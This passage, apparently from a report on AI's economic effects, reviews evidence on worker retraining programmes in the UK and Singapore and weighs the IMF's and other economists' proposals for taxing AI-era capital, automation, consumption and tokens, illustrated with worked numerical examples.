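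Evidence about actual courses is much scarcer. In *Bridging Skills and Employment*, Freund, Novella and Rosas reviewed evaluations of advanced digital training and found few that could establish cause and effect. The available studies suggest such courses can help people move into technology jobs, although Hyman and colleagues attribute the gains from US retraining mainly to people moving away from AI-exposed work.

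The best summary of the evidence on job training in general is a review of 56 randomised US studies by David Roodman, an independent researcher, and Maxim Massenkoff of the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs*, the offer of a training place raises employment by two to three percentage points and earnings by about $1,000 a year, at a cost of about $13,000. Programmes that train people with employers in a growing industry and place them directly into jobs do several times better, but attempts to copy them have often failed. These results are a reasonable starting point for predicting what an AI course would achieve, since there is no obvious reason to expect it to do much better than other training.

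The UK government's *AI Skills Boost* (2026) programme aims to train 10 million workers in AI skills by 2030. Its partners had reported just over a million completed courses by January 2026, but one person can be counted more than once, and the figure includes the partner companies' own staff. The government cites the pay premium that Jaumotte and colleagues found in UK advertisements for jobs requiring AI skills, but this does not show how a short course affects someone's pay.

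The government also estimates that the programme could add more than £7.5 billion a year to the economy. It assumed that training makes each worker 1 percent more productive, then multiplied that gain by average output of about £77,000 and by 10 million workers. It calls the estimate highly uncertain and plans to measure the actual returns.

Results from an older English scheme, Skills Bootcamps, depend heavily on how success is measured. The bootcamps are short courses for adults, most of them in digital skills. Mellor reports in *Bootcamp 'outcomes' remained elusive in 2022-23, new figures show* that 42,340 people started one that year and that 37 percent went on to a new job or apprenticeship, progress in their current job, or new business. That figure is hard to judge without a comparison. According to FE Week's *Bootcamp job interviews treated as tick box exercise third year participants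 say*, 60 percent of learners who answered a survey had a new job title after the course, against 33 percent of 289 people who had applied for a place without success. The courses probably helped, though by less than the 27-point gap, because colleges and employers tend to choose the most promising applicants.

### Results from Singapore

Singapore has gone further than most countries with SkillsFuture, a national programme that subsidises courses throughout working life. SkillsFuture Singapore's *More than 1 in 2 eligible Singaporeans aged 30-75 utilised SkillsFuture Credit* reports that 123,000 people in mid-career took courses directly linked to employment in 2025, up from 112,000 the year before. The government also introduced an allowance for people who study full-time, which addresses one of the main reasons adults do not retrain. Only 5,300 people received it in 2025, and the government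 planned to extend it to part-time courses from March 2026.

SkillsFuture's Career Transition Programme trains people for a new field before they look for work. Singapore's Ministry of Education (2026) reports that 8,000 people completed the programme's computing and communications courses between June 2022 and March 2025, and that 44 percent found a new role or job within six months. The ministry did not track their wages because, it said, many other things affect pay. Without a comparison group, it is impossible to tell how many of the roughly 3,500 people who found a new role or job would have done so without the training.

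Under a separate scheme, the Career Conversion Programme, employers hire people before training them. The Singapore Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on Effectiveness of SkillsFuture Programmes* says that about nine in ten participants stayed employed for at least 24 months and about seven in ten earned more than in their last job. These figures look far better than 44 percent, but everyone in the scheme already had a job when the training began. Employers also choose whom to hire, and presumably pass over the applicants who most need help.

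Training may still work better when people have a job in which to use it. Singapore's Institute for Adult Learning (2025) found that structured training alone does not lead to significant wage gains, and that its effect depends on people's education and the skills their jobs require. A clerk who learns to automate reports gains little if her employer still wants them done by hand. This supports the IMF's call for apprenticeships, which combine a job with training. But apprenticeships need employers willing to take on beginners, and firms have been hiring fewer beginners in the occupations most exposed to AI.

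## How taxes could share the gains from AI

Apprenticeships, retraining and unemployment benefits cost money, and governments raise much of their money by taxing pay. If AI moves income from workers to the owners of companies, governments will collect a smaller share of a larger economy. In their 2024 note for the IMF, Brollo and colleagues recommended stronger taxes on income from capital and advised against a special tax on AI. Other economists would tax automation directly, tax consumption more heavily or give the public a stake in AI companies.

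### How a richer country can collect less tax

The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive. The rest goes to owners of capital, such as shareholders and landlords. Suppose an insurer replaces ten clerks with software. The money it paid them now goes partly to the software company and partly to its own profits, and customers may get some of it through lower prices. The clerks may find other work, but if it pays less, a larger part of the country's income may go to shareholders while the country produces more.

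In an invented country, AI raises output by 10 percent while the labour share falls from 60 to 50 percent:

| $ billion | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Wages | 600 | 550 |
| Capital income | 400 | 550 |
| Revenue from taxing wages at 30 percent and capital income at 20 percent | 260 | 275 |
| Revenue from taxing wages at 30 percent and capital income at 5 percent | 200 | 192.5 |

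If a government taxes capital income at 20 percent, its revenue falls from 26 to 25 percent of output, but it still collects more money than before because output has grown. At a rate of only 5 percent, it collects less money than before even though the country is richer, at a time when more people need help.

Total wages fall in this example because the labour share shrinks faster than output grows, but they could also rise. Brollo and colleagues found that in the milder version of their simulation, output rose by about 17 percent while the labour share fell by 5 percentage points, from 61 percent to 56 percent. Total wages would therefore be about 7 percent higher. Tax revenue from wages would also grow, but more slowly than the economy.

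About three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to Korinek and Lockwood (2026) in *The future of tax policy*, although their figure appears to count retirement income as labour. Brollo and colleagues calculate that advanced economies taxed labour and capital at similar average rates in the early 1980s, but that by 2018 the average rate on capital was almost 10 percentage points lower than the rate on labour.

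Lower taxes on companies may have reduced the labour share. Using data from 42 economies, Brollo and colleagues estimate that changes in corporate and personal tax rates between 2005 and 2018 lowered the labour share by 0.58 percentage points in advanced economies. The effect is small, and part of it may reflect a change in how people report their income rather than how they earn it. When a government taxes profits less than wages, a self-employed consultant has a reason to report her income as profit.

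### Pay and wealth in IMF simulations

Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025), in *AI Adoption and Inequality*, simulated how AI might affect inequality in the United Kingdom, using survey data on 28,588 employees from 2016 to early 2020. About 60 percent of workers at the 90th percentile of income had jobs highly exposed to AI, compared with 15 percent at the 10th percentile. High earners also owned the most wealth and held more of it in shares and other high-return assets. AI could therefore cut their pay while raising their investment income.

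In the simulation, AI lets capital do more of the tasks in exposed occupations. This displaces some workers, but it also increases the return on capital and raises productivity, which pushes up wages in general. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 if everyone has the same amount to 100 if one person has everything.

| Change | Past automation | AI, with adoption fixed | AI, if firms choose how much to adopt |
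|---|---|---|---|
| Wage Gini (points) | +2.05 | −1.73 | −3.91 |
| Wealth Gini (points) | +6.89 | +7.18 | +13.67 |
| Output (percent) | +9.6 | +10.6 | +20.7 |
| Average wages (percent) | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.5 |

Firms adopt much more AI when they can choose, because automating a $100,000 job saves more than automating a $30,000 one. Output then rises by a fifth while average wages hardly move, so owners of capital receive almost all the gain. The pay gap narrows, but partly because high earners earn less.

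The fall in wage inequality depends on AI replacing high earners. When Rockall and colleagues allowed AI to also assist high earners, those workers' pay fell less, and low earners gained less or even lost. Simulations that Cazzaniga and colleagues ran for the IMF in 2024 suggest that pay inequality could rise. In a passage that Computer Weekly quotes, they say that high earners whom AI strongly assists can expect a "more-than-proportional" rise in pay. IMF economists disagree about how AI will affect pay inequality, but AI increases wealth inequality in both sets of simulations.

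The size of these effects is much less certain than their direction. Rockall and colleagues assumed that the cost of adopting AI would fall by 80 percent between 2014 and 2048, because the price of industrial robots fell that much between 1980 and 2014. Barhoumi and colleagues report that the price of using some leading AI models has already dropped by more than 99 percent. The changes could therefore come sooner than in the simulation, although firms must also spend time and money reorganising work around AI.

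### How tax rules can favour software over staff

Taxes can make a firm choose software even when a worker would do the same job for less. Suppose an insurer could hire a clerk to process claims for $40,000 a year or buy a software licence for $42,000. Employers pay a 10 percent payroll tax, the clerk pays 15 percent income tax, and companies pay 25 percent tax on profits. Half of the licence fee is profit for the software company.

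| | Clerk | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Wage or licence fee | $40,000 | $42,000 |
| Payroll tax | $4,000 | none |
| **Cost to the insurer** | **$44,000** | **$42,000** |
| Income tax on the wage | $6,000 | none |
| Tax on the software company's profit | none | $5,250 |
| Tax on the insurer's extra $2,000 profit | none | $500 |
| **Total tax revenue** | **$10,000** | **$5,750** |

The insurer would keep the clerk if there were no taxes, but taxes make the software cheaper, so it buys the software and the government loses $4,250. The software company's staff also pay income tax, which reduces the loss. But if the company is abroad, the government may collect little more than the $500. With a payroll tax below 5 percent, the clerk would have been cheaper.

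The timing of tax deductions also matters. Suppose the insurer instead buys software outright for $120,000 and uses it for three years. If it must spread the deduction evenly, it saves $10,000 in tax at the end of each year. At an interest rate of 8 percent, those savings are worth about $25,800 on the day of purchase. If it can deduct the whole price immediately, it saves $30,000, which makes the software about $4,200 cheaper.

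Letting firms deduct the cost of software immediately is not obviously unfair to workers, since firms also deduct wages as they pay them. Payroll and income taxes are then the main difference between how software and labour are taxed. But an immediate deduction favours software over other investments, such as office buildings, if firms have to deduct the cost of those slowly.

Brollo and colleagues used the marginal effective tax rate to compare how countries tax different investments. This rate measures how much tax raises the return an investment must earn to break even. If investors need a 5 percent return after tax and the investment must earn 6.25 percent before tax to provide it, the rate is 20 percent (1.25 ÷ 6.25).

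They used buildings as the benchmark because offices and factories generally make workers more productive, whereas software tends to replace them. One estimate they cite implies that if software became 1 percent cheaper relative to labour, firms would use about 1.7 percent more of it relative to labour. Computer hardware tends to help skilled workers and replace less skilled ones.

Most economies tax software and computer hardware more heavily than buildings, which discourages automation. The exceptions include Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Singapore and the United States. The United States began allowing an immediate deduction for software and computers in 2018, and Germany took a similar approach in 2021. Almost every country gives purchased patents and trademarks favourable tax treatment, probably because governments want to encourage innovation.

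Brollo and colleagues advise countries that offer generous deductions for labour-replacing software to reconsider them. They also warn that countries with much heavier taxes on such investments may be holding back AI and productivity. Both points are sensible, but the categories are crude, because a program that replaces a claims clerk and one that helps an architect design a hospital both count as software, so a change in the deduction would affect them equally.

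### Why Brollo and colleagues rejected a special tax on AI

The same difficulty is one of the main reasons Brollo and colleagues advised against a special tax on AI. Tax law sorts assets by features such as how long they last, not by whether they replace people, and the same AI system might both help a lawyer write contracts and do a paralegal's work. Companies could also relabel AI as something else or run it from another country to avoid the tax. Even an effective tax might slow useful investment, including in AI that helps workers.

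Their own simulation is more favorable to the idea. They compared a temporary tax on automation with a tax on wages as ways to fund unemployment benefits while workers moved between sectors. The automation tax led firms to replace fewer people, so unemployment rose less, but lower productivity held wages down. Compared with the wage tax, it left people worse off overall when changing sector was fairly easy, but better off when changing was very difficult, even if the government placed no value on redistribution.

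Their objection is therefore mostly practical. They accept that the case for a tax would be stronger if AI displaced people faster and more deeply than earlier automation did, but AI would still be just as hard to define.

They also considered charging firms that lay people off, since each layoff adds to the cost of public benefits. But firms may hire less if layoffs are expensive, which could worsen the slowdown in hiring that AI already seems to be causing.

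### Economic theories of an automation tax

The usual starting point is a 1971 result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed that, under certain conditions, taxes should not distort how firms produce, even if every available tax has some harmful side effect. A government does better to let firms produce as much as they can and then redistribute the income. An automation tax breaks this rule because it makes firms use people where machines would be cheaper. Economists who favour such a tax argue that at least one of the conditions does not hold.

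In the model of Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), the labour market does not work smoothly. For example, a worker might earn $20 an hour, but if she lost her job, her time would be worth only $10 an hour. If a machine can do her work for $18 an hour, her employer saves $2 an hour by replacing her, but society spends $18 to free up time worth $10. A tax of $3 an hour on the machine would prevent the switch. It would still allow a switch to a machine that costs $8 an hour, which would benefit society.

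Even so, Brollo and colleagues point out that the automation tax in this model is a second choice. If the government can freely change its general taxes, it can correct the problem by taxing capital more and labour less. The model therefore supports the IMF economists' preference for capital taxes about as well as it supports a robot tax.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022) focus on people who cannot change occupation. Taxing robots raises demand for these workers and so protects their pay. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) summarises this as a case for a tax during the transition, while displaced workers cannot yet change occupation. The tax loses its purpose once they have retired or retrained. Beraja and Zorzi also support only a temporary tax, but their reason is that displaced workers often cannot borrow to get through a bad period.

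Costinot and Werning (2023) study how robots affect the distribution of wages. A government that lacks good ways to redistribute income afterwards may do better to limit the damage to wages by taxing robots. They estimate that the best tax would be between 1 and 3.7 percent of a robot's price, or $1,000 to $3,700 on a $100,000 robot. A tax that small would change the decisions only of firms that were nearly undecided about buying a robot.

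| Economists | Problem the tax would address | When the case weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo | Firms ignore the social cost of displacing people | The government can rebalance general taxes on labour and capital |
| Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles | Some workers cannot change occupation | Those workers retire or retrain |
| Beraja and Zorzi | Displaced workers cannot borrow | The transition ends |
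| Costinot and Werning | Robots widen pay gaps | The government has better ways to redistribute |

These economists were mostly thinking about industrial robots, which may be a poor guide to AI. If AI replaces highly paid workers, as Rockall and colleagues assume in their main simulation, a tax that slows AI could widen pay gaps. Thuemmel (2023) found that even for robots, the best policy could be either a tax or a subsidy. Robots mainly replace people in routine jobs with middling pay, so protecting those jobs narrows the gap between middle and high earners but widens the gap between middle and low earners.

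*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) says that a tax becomes worthwhile when people in cognitive jobs start to consider manual work, a condition specific to AI. Georgieva's remark about young people serving coffee is only weak evidence of such a change, because those graduates were failing to get office work, not choosing to leave it. A government would need much better data to set a tax on this basis.

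### Taxing capital income and excess profits

Brollo and colleagues want to tax capital income more effectively because it goes to so few people. In European countries, the top tenth of earners from work receive 20 to 30 percent of all labour income, whereas the top tenth of recipients of capital income get 60 to 95 percent of it. Taxing both kinds of income at similar rates would also give people less reason to disguise pay as profit. They suggest several changes:

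- **Corporate tax.** Governments could use the global minimum tax, an agreement meant to limit how far countries undercut each other, to reverse earlier cuts.
- **Excess profits.** A supplementary tax could apply to profits that companies earn from market power, in any industry and not only in AI.
- **Information exchange.** Tax authorities already tell each other about accounts that foreigners hold, and could make better use of this to find undeclared income abroad.
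- **Capital gains.** Many countries tax these less than other income, and only when the owner sells.

Capital gains taxes could matter a great deal if AI makes some shares far more valuable. Suppose a founder's shares rise from $1 million to $100 million and she keeps them until she dies. Under the US rule that Brollo and colleagues describe, her heirs could sell them the next day and nobody would pay income tax on the $99 million gain.

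An excess-profits tax applies only to returns above the level that investors need. For example, suppose a company invests $10 billion and its investors require a return of 10 percent, or $1 billion a year. If it earns $4 billion a year, a 20 percent surcharge on the extra $3 billion raises $600 million. The company still earns far more than its investors require, so in theory the tax does not discourage the investment. In practice, it is hard to tell excess profit from a reward for risk. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) note in *Public finance in the age of AI* that a high return may just compensate investors for the chance of a loss. If a government taxes successful investments heavily and gives nothing back on failed ones, it will discourage some people from investing.

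The note also recommends a carbon levy for a different purpose, to charge for the pollution from generating electricity for AI servers. A data centre running on solar power would pay less than one running on coal, whereas a tax on AI itself would apply to both equally. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses similar reasoning more widely and looks for particular harms from AI that might each justify their own tax.

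An ordinary capital tax can reduce inequality but also lower output and wages. Rockall and colleagues simulated a 15 percent tax on the use of all capital, with the revenue paid out equally to all households. Compared with AI adoption without the tax, the wealth Gini fell by 3.74 points, and the Gini for wages plus the payments fell by 3.44. But output fell by 26.9 percent and average wages by 11.8 percent. Even with the 20.7 percent gain from AI, output would be about 12 percent lower than without AI.

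Such a large loss from a 15 percent tax is hard to believe. Most of the effective tax rates on new investment in Brollo and colleagues' data are already between 12.5 and 35 percent, although the two kinds of rate are not directly comparable. The simulation is better evidence that a trade-off exists than of its size. It also shows that the tax reduces inequality mainly through the payments. Before those payments, the tax widens wage inequality by 0.70 points because firms replace fewer high earners.

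*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion about taxing profits. Suppose a firm earns $110 if it automates a task and $100 if it doesn't. A 20 percent profit tax leaves $88 or $80, so the firm still automates. In symbols, the firm now maximises

(1 − t) × profit

where t is the tax rate. Multiplying every option by the same number does not change which is best. A fixed charge of $15 for automating the task would leave $95 against $100, and the firm would keep its worker.

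The two papers describe different taxes. Rockall and colleagues consider a tax on the use of capital, which makes machines cost more relative to people. *The AI Layoff Trap* considers a tax on the profit left after a firm has deducted all its costs. This kind of profit tax can raise money without slowing AI, but it won't save many jobs. Brollo and colleagues hope that higher capital taxes will both raise revenue and limit excessive displacement of workers. A government can pursue both aims, but it will probably need a different tax for each, and slowing displacement is more likely to reduce output than raising revenue is.

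### Taxing consumption and the use of AI

Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes if AI made human labour much less important. A consumption tax reaches anyone who spends, whether the money came from a wage or a dividend. They show that a constant rate c has the same effect as a tax on wages and on existing wealth at a rate of

c ÷ (1 + c)

With a 25 percent consumption tax, something that costs $100 before tax sells for $125. Every dollar then buys a fifth less, the same as if the government had taken 20 percent of everyone's wages and savings. Future investment returns are not taxed any further, so people have no new reason to save less.

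The usual objection to taxing consumption is that poor households spend nearly all of their income and rich ones don't. Korinek and Lockwood reply that governments can return the money through benefits, or tax each person's annual spending at rising rates. They differ from Brollo and colleagues mainly over ordinary investment returns, which the IMF economists would tax more and Korinek and Lockwood would tax only as a fallback. Korinek is an unpaid member of an advisory council of Anthropic, which had no input into the analysis.

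Korinek and Lockwood judge AI taxes by whether they fall on consumers or on investment:

| Proposed tax | What the government would tax | Their view while people are still the main consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Digital services tax | Consumers' spending on AI services | Suitable |
| Robot services tax | Consumers' spending on, say, robot cleaning | Suitable |
| Token tax | The amount of text or other output AI produces | Suitable for consumers, with businesses exempt |
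| Robot tax | Robots themselves | Discourages investment |
| Compute tax | Chips and data centres | Discourages investment |

They would consider taxing robots and computing power only in a far more extreme future, in which AI systems ran companies and reinvested most of what they earned. Human consumption might then be too small a share of the economy for taxes on it to fund the government. In a simple model of that future, the best annual tax rate on AI systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4 percent. A higher tax would let people consume more now but leave less capital to grow.

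*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) argues that researchers should prioritise token taxes. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models process. The seller would add a surcharge to the price of using a model, so a country could collect the tax even if the data centre was abroad. This is an advantage for the many countries that buy AI but don't build it.

However, the exemption for businesses limits what the tax could do. The insurer in the earlier example would pay nothing on its claims software, even though that sort of AI replaces clerks. Taxing business use would cover the software, but the tax would build up as each firm passed it on to the next. Falling prices are also a problem for a fixed charge per token. A charge of $1 per million tokens adds 10 percent to a price of $10, but if the price fell to 10 cents, the same charge would be ten times the price. A percentage tax would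 avoid this, but it would raise less from each token as prices fell.

### Public wealth funds

A government could also own part of the AI industry through a public wealth fund, which would buy shares and use the dividends for public services or payments to citizens. Korinek and Lockwood see this as a kind of insurance. The shares should do well if AI replaces many workers and tax revenue falls, while if AI disappoints, the fund earns little but wages and the taxes on them probably hold up.

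They also mention windfall clauses, in which AI companies promise to share any exceptional profits, and "universal basic capital", which would give everyone shares. Windfall clauses are voluntary, so they depend on companies agreeing before they know how rich they might become.

South Korean politicians have raised similar ideas. The Spectator Australia reports that Kim Yong-beom proposed a "people's dividend" that large AI companies would pay to citizens, and that President Lee Jae Myung suggested a robot tax resembling a payroll tax.

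Norway built its wealth fund from oil revenue, but most governments would have to raise taxes, borrow, or require companies to hand over shares to create one. Borrowing to buy shares would be risky. The IMF's *Fiscal Monitor* (2026), its April report on public finances, lists a fall in AI-related share prices among the dangers to government budgets and includes a scenario in which US shares drop by 20 percent. A country that had borrowed $100 billion to buy AI-related shares would lose $20 billion if they fell in line with the market, and it would probably lose tax revenue as well.

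### The IMF's position in 2026

IMF economists discussed taxes again at the December 2025 workshop that Barhoumi and colleagues summarised in April. About 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts considered two possible five-year scenarios. In both, AI becomes able to do a wide range of mental and manual work by the early 2030s. In one, regulation, skill shortages and public resistance slow its spread, and in the other it spreads quickly through the whole economy. They first worked out what would happen under existing policies and then discussed how governments could respond.

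The participants expected revenue from wages to shrink, especially if AI spread quickly. Higher corporate taxes might replace only part of that revenue, because companies can move and countries compete to attract them. Barhoumi and colleagues therefore put more emphasis on taxing individuals' income from capital, and on taxing excess profits in ways that discourage investment as little as possible. They advise against "blunt 'robot taxes'".

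This is close to the 2024 advice, but less optimistic about corporate tax. The participants did not calculate how much any tax would raise. They assumed rapid progress in AI, so their agreement is not evidence of how likely either future is.

Georgieva proposed no tax changes in January, but in October she briefly advised governments to "calibrate" taxes so that they do not "excessively favor or impede automation". Three days earlier she had warned that AI could tilt the economy towards capital and away from labour, according to The Irish Times.

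Her advice could lead to different policies in different countries. The United States and Germany might make their tax deductions for software less generous, while a country that taxes software much more than buildings might make them more generous. She did not say how much favourable treatment is too much. She also did not repeat the 2024 call for stronger taxes on capital income, and a government could follow her advice on automation without raising more money.

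### Debt, mobile capital and weak tax administration

Governments may have to pay for benefits and training years before AI brings in more revenue, and many are already deep in debt. The IMF puts global public debt at 93.9 percent of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what an economy produces in a year) in 2025 and expects it to reach 100 percent in 2029. Interest payments rose from 2 percent to nearly 3 percent of GDP in four years. US debt could rise from 124 percent of GDP in 2025 to 142 percent in 2031.

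In Bangkok in October, Georgieva said a "heavy load of public debt" was limiting governments' options, according to Xinhua's *IMF, World Bank warn of mounting debt, divergent AI boom* (2026). She asked finance ministers to cut deficits. Governments will find it hard to do that while funding more generous unemployment insurance and retraining, unless they raise taxes or cut other spending.

Faster growth would help. If a government's other spending matches its revenue, its debt changes each year by roughly

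change in debt ratio = (interest rate − growth rate) × debt ratio

where growth and interest are both measured in the same terms, either before or after inflation. Georgieva thinks AI could add about half a percentage point a year to world growth over the next decade. With debt at 100 percent of GDP, that would improve the ratio by about half a point a year. But Barhoumi and colleagues warn that interest rates could rise before the growth arrives, if investors expect AI to transform the economy. A rise of half a point would eventually cancel the benefit. They see little sign of this in interest rates so far.

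Capital is also much easier to move than people. A clerk in Lyon pays tax in France, but the company that sells the software replacing her may book its profits in another country and run its servers in a third. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) concludes that many capital taxes would need international cooperation. Information exchange helps France tax a French shareholder with an account abroad, but does not give it the right to tax a foreign company's profits. Barhoumi and colleagues expect the largest revenue losses in countries that mainly buy AI services from elsewhere.

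Weak tax administration is a bigger obstacle in poorer countries, where so much work is informal that an elaborate tax on excess profits would be hard to run. In October 2025 the IMF (2025) was still urging countries with weak tax systems to aim for revenue above 15 percent of GDP. Developing economies also tend to tax capital income more than labour income, because few people pay personal income tax and governments rely more on taxing companies. The 2024 note's concern about lightly taxed capital therefore applies less to them than to rich countries.

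Era Dabla-Norris, one of the two economists who led the 2024 note, told a briefing in April 2026 that AI could tighten tax administration, Fortune (2026) reports. For example, a tax office could use it to compare a shop's declared sales with its card payments. But that works only where digital records exist, and the countries that most need the revenue often have the fewest.
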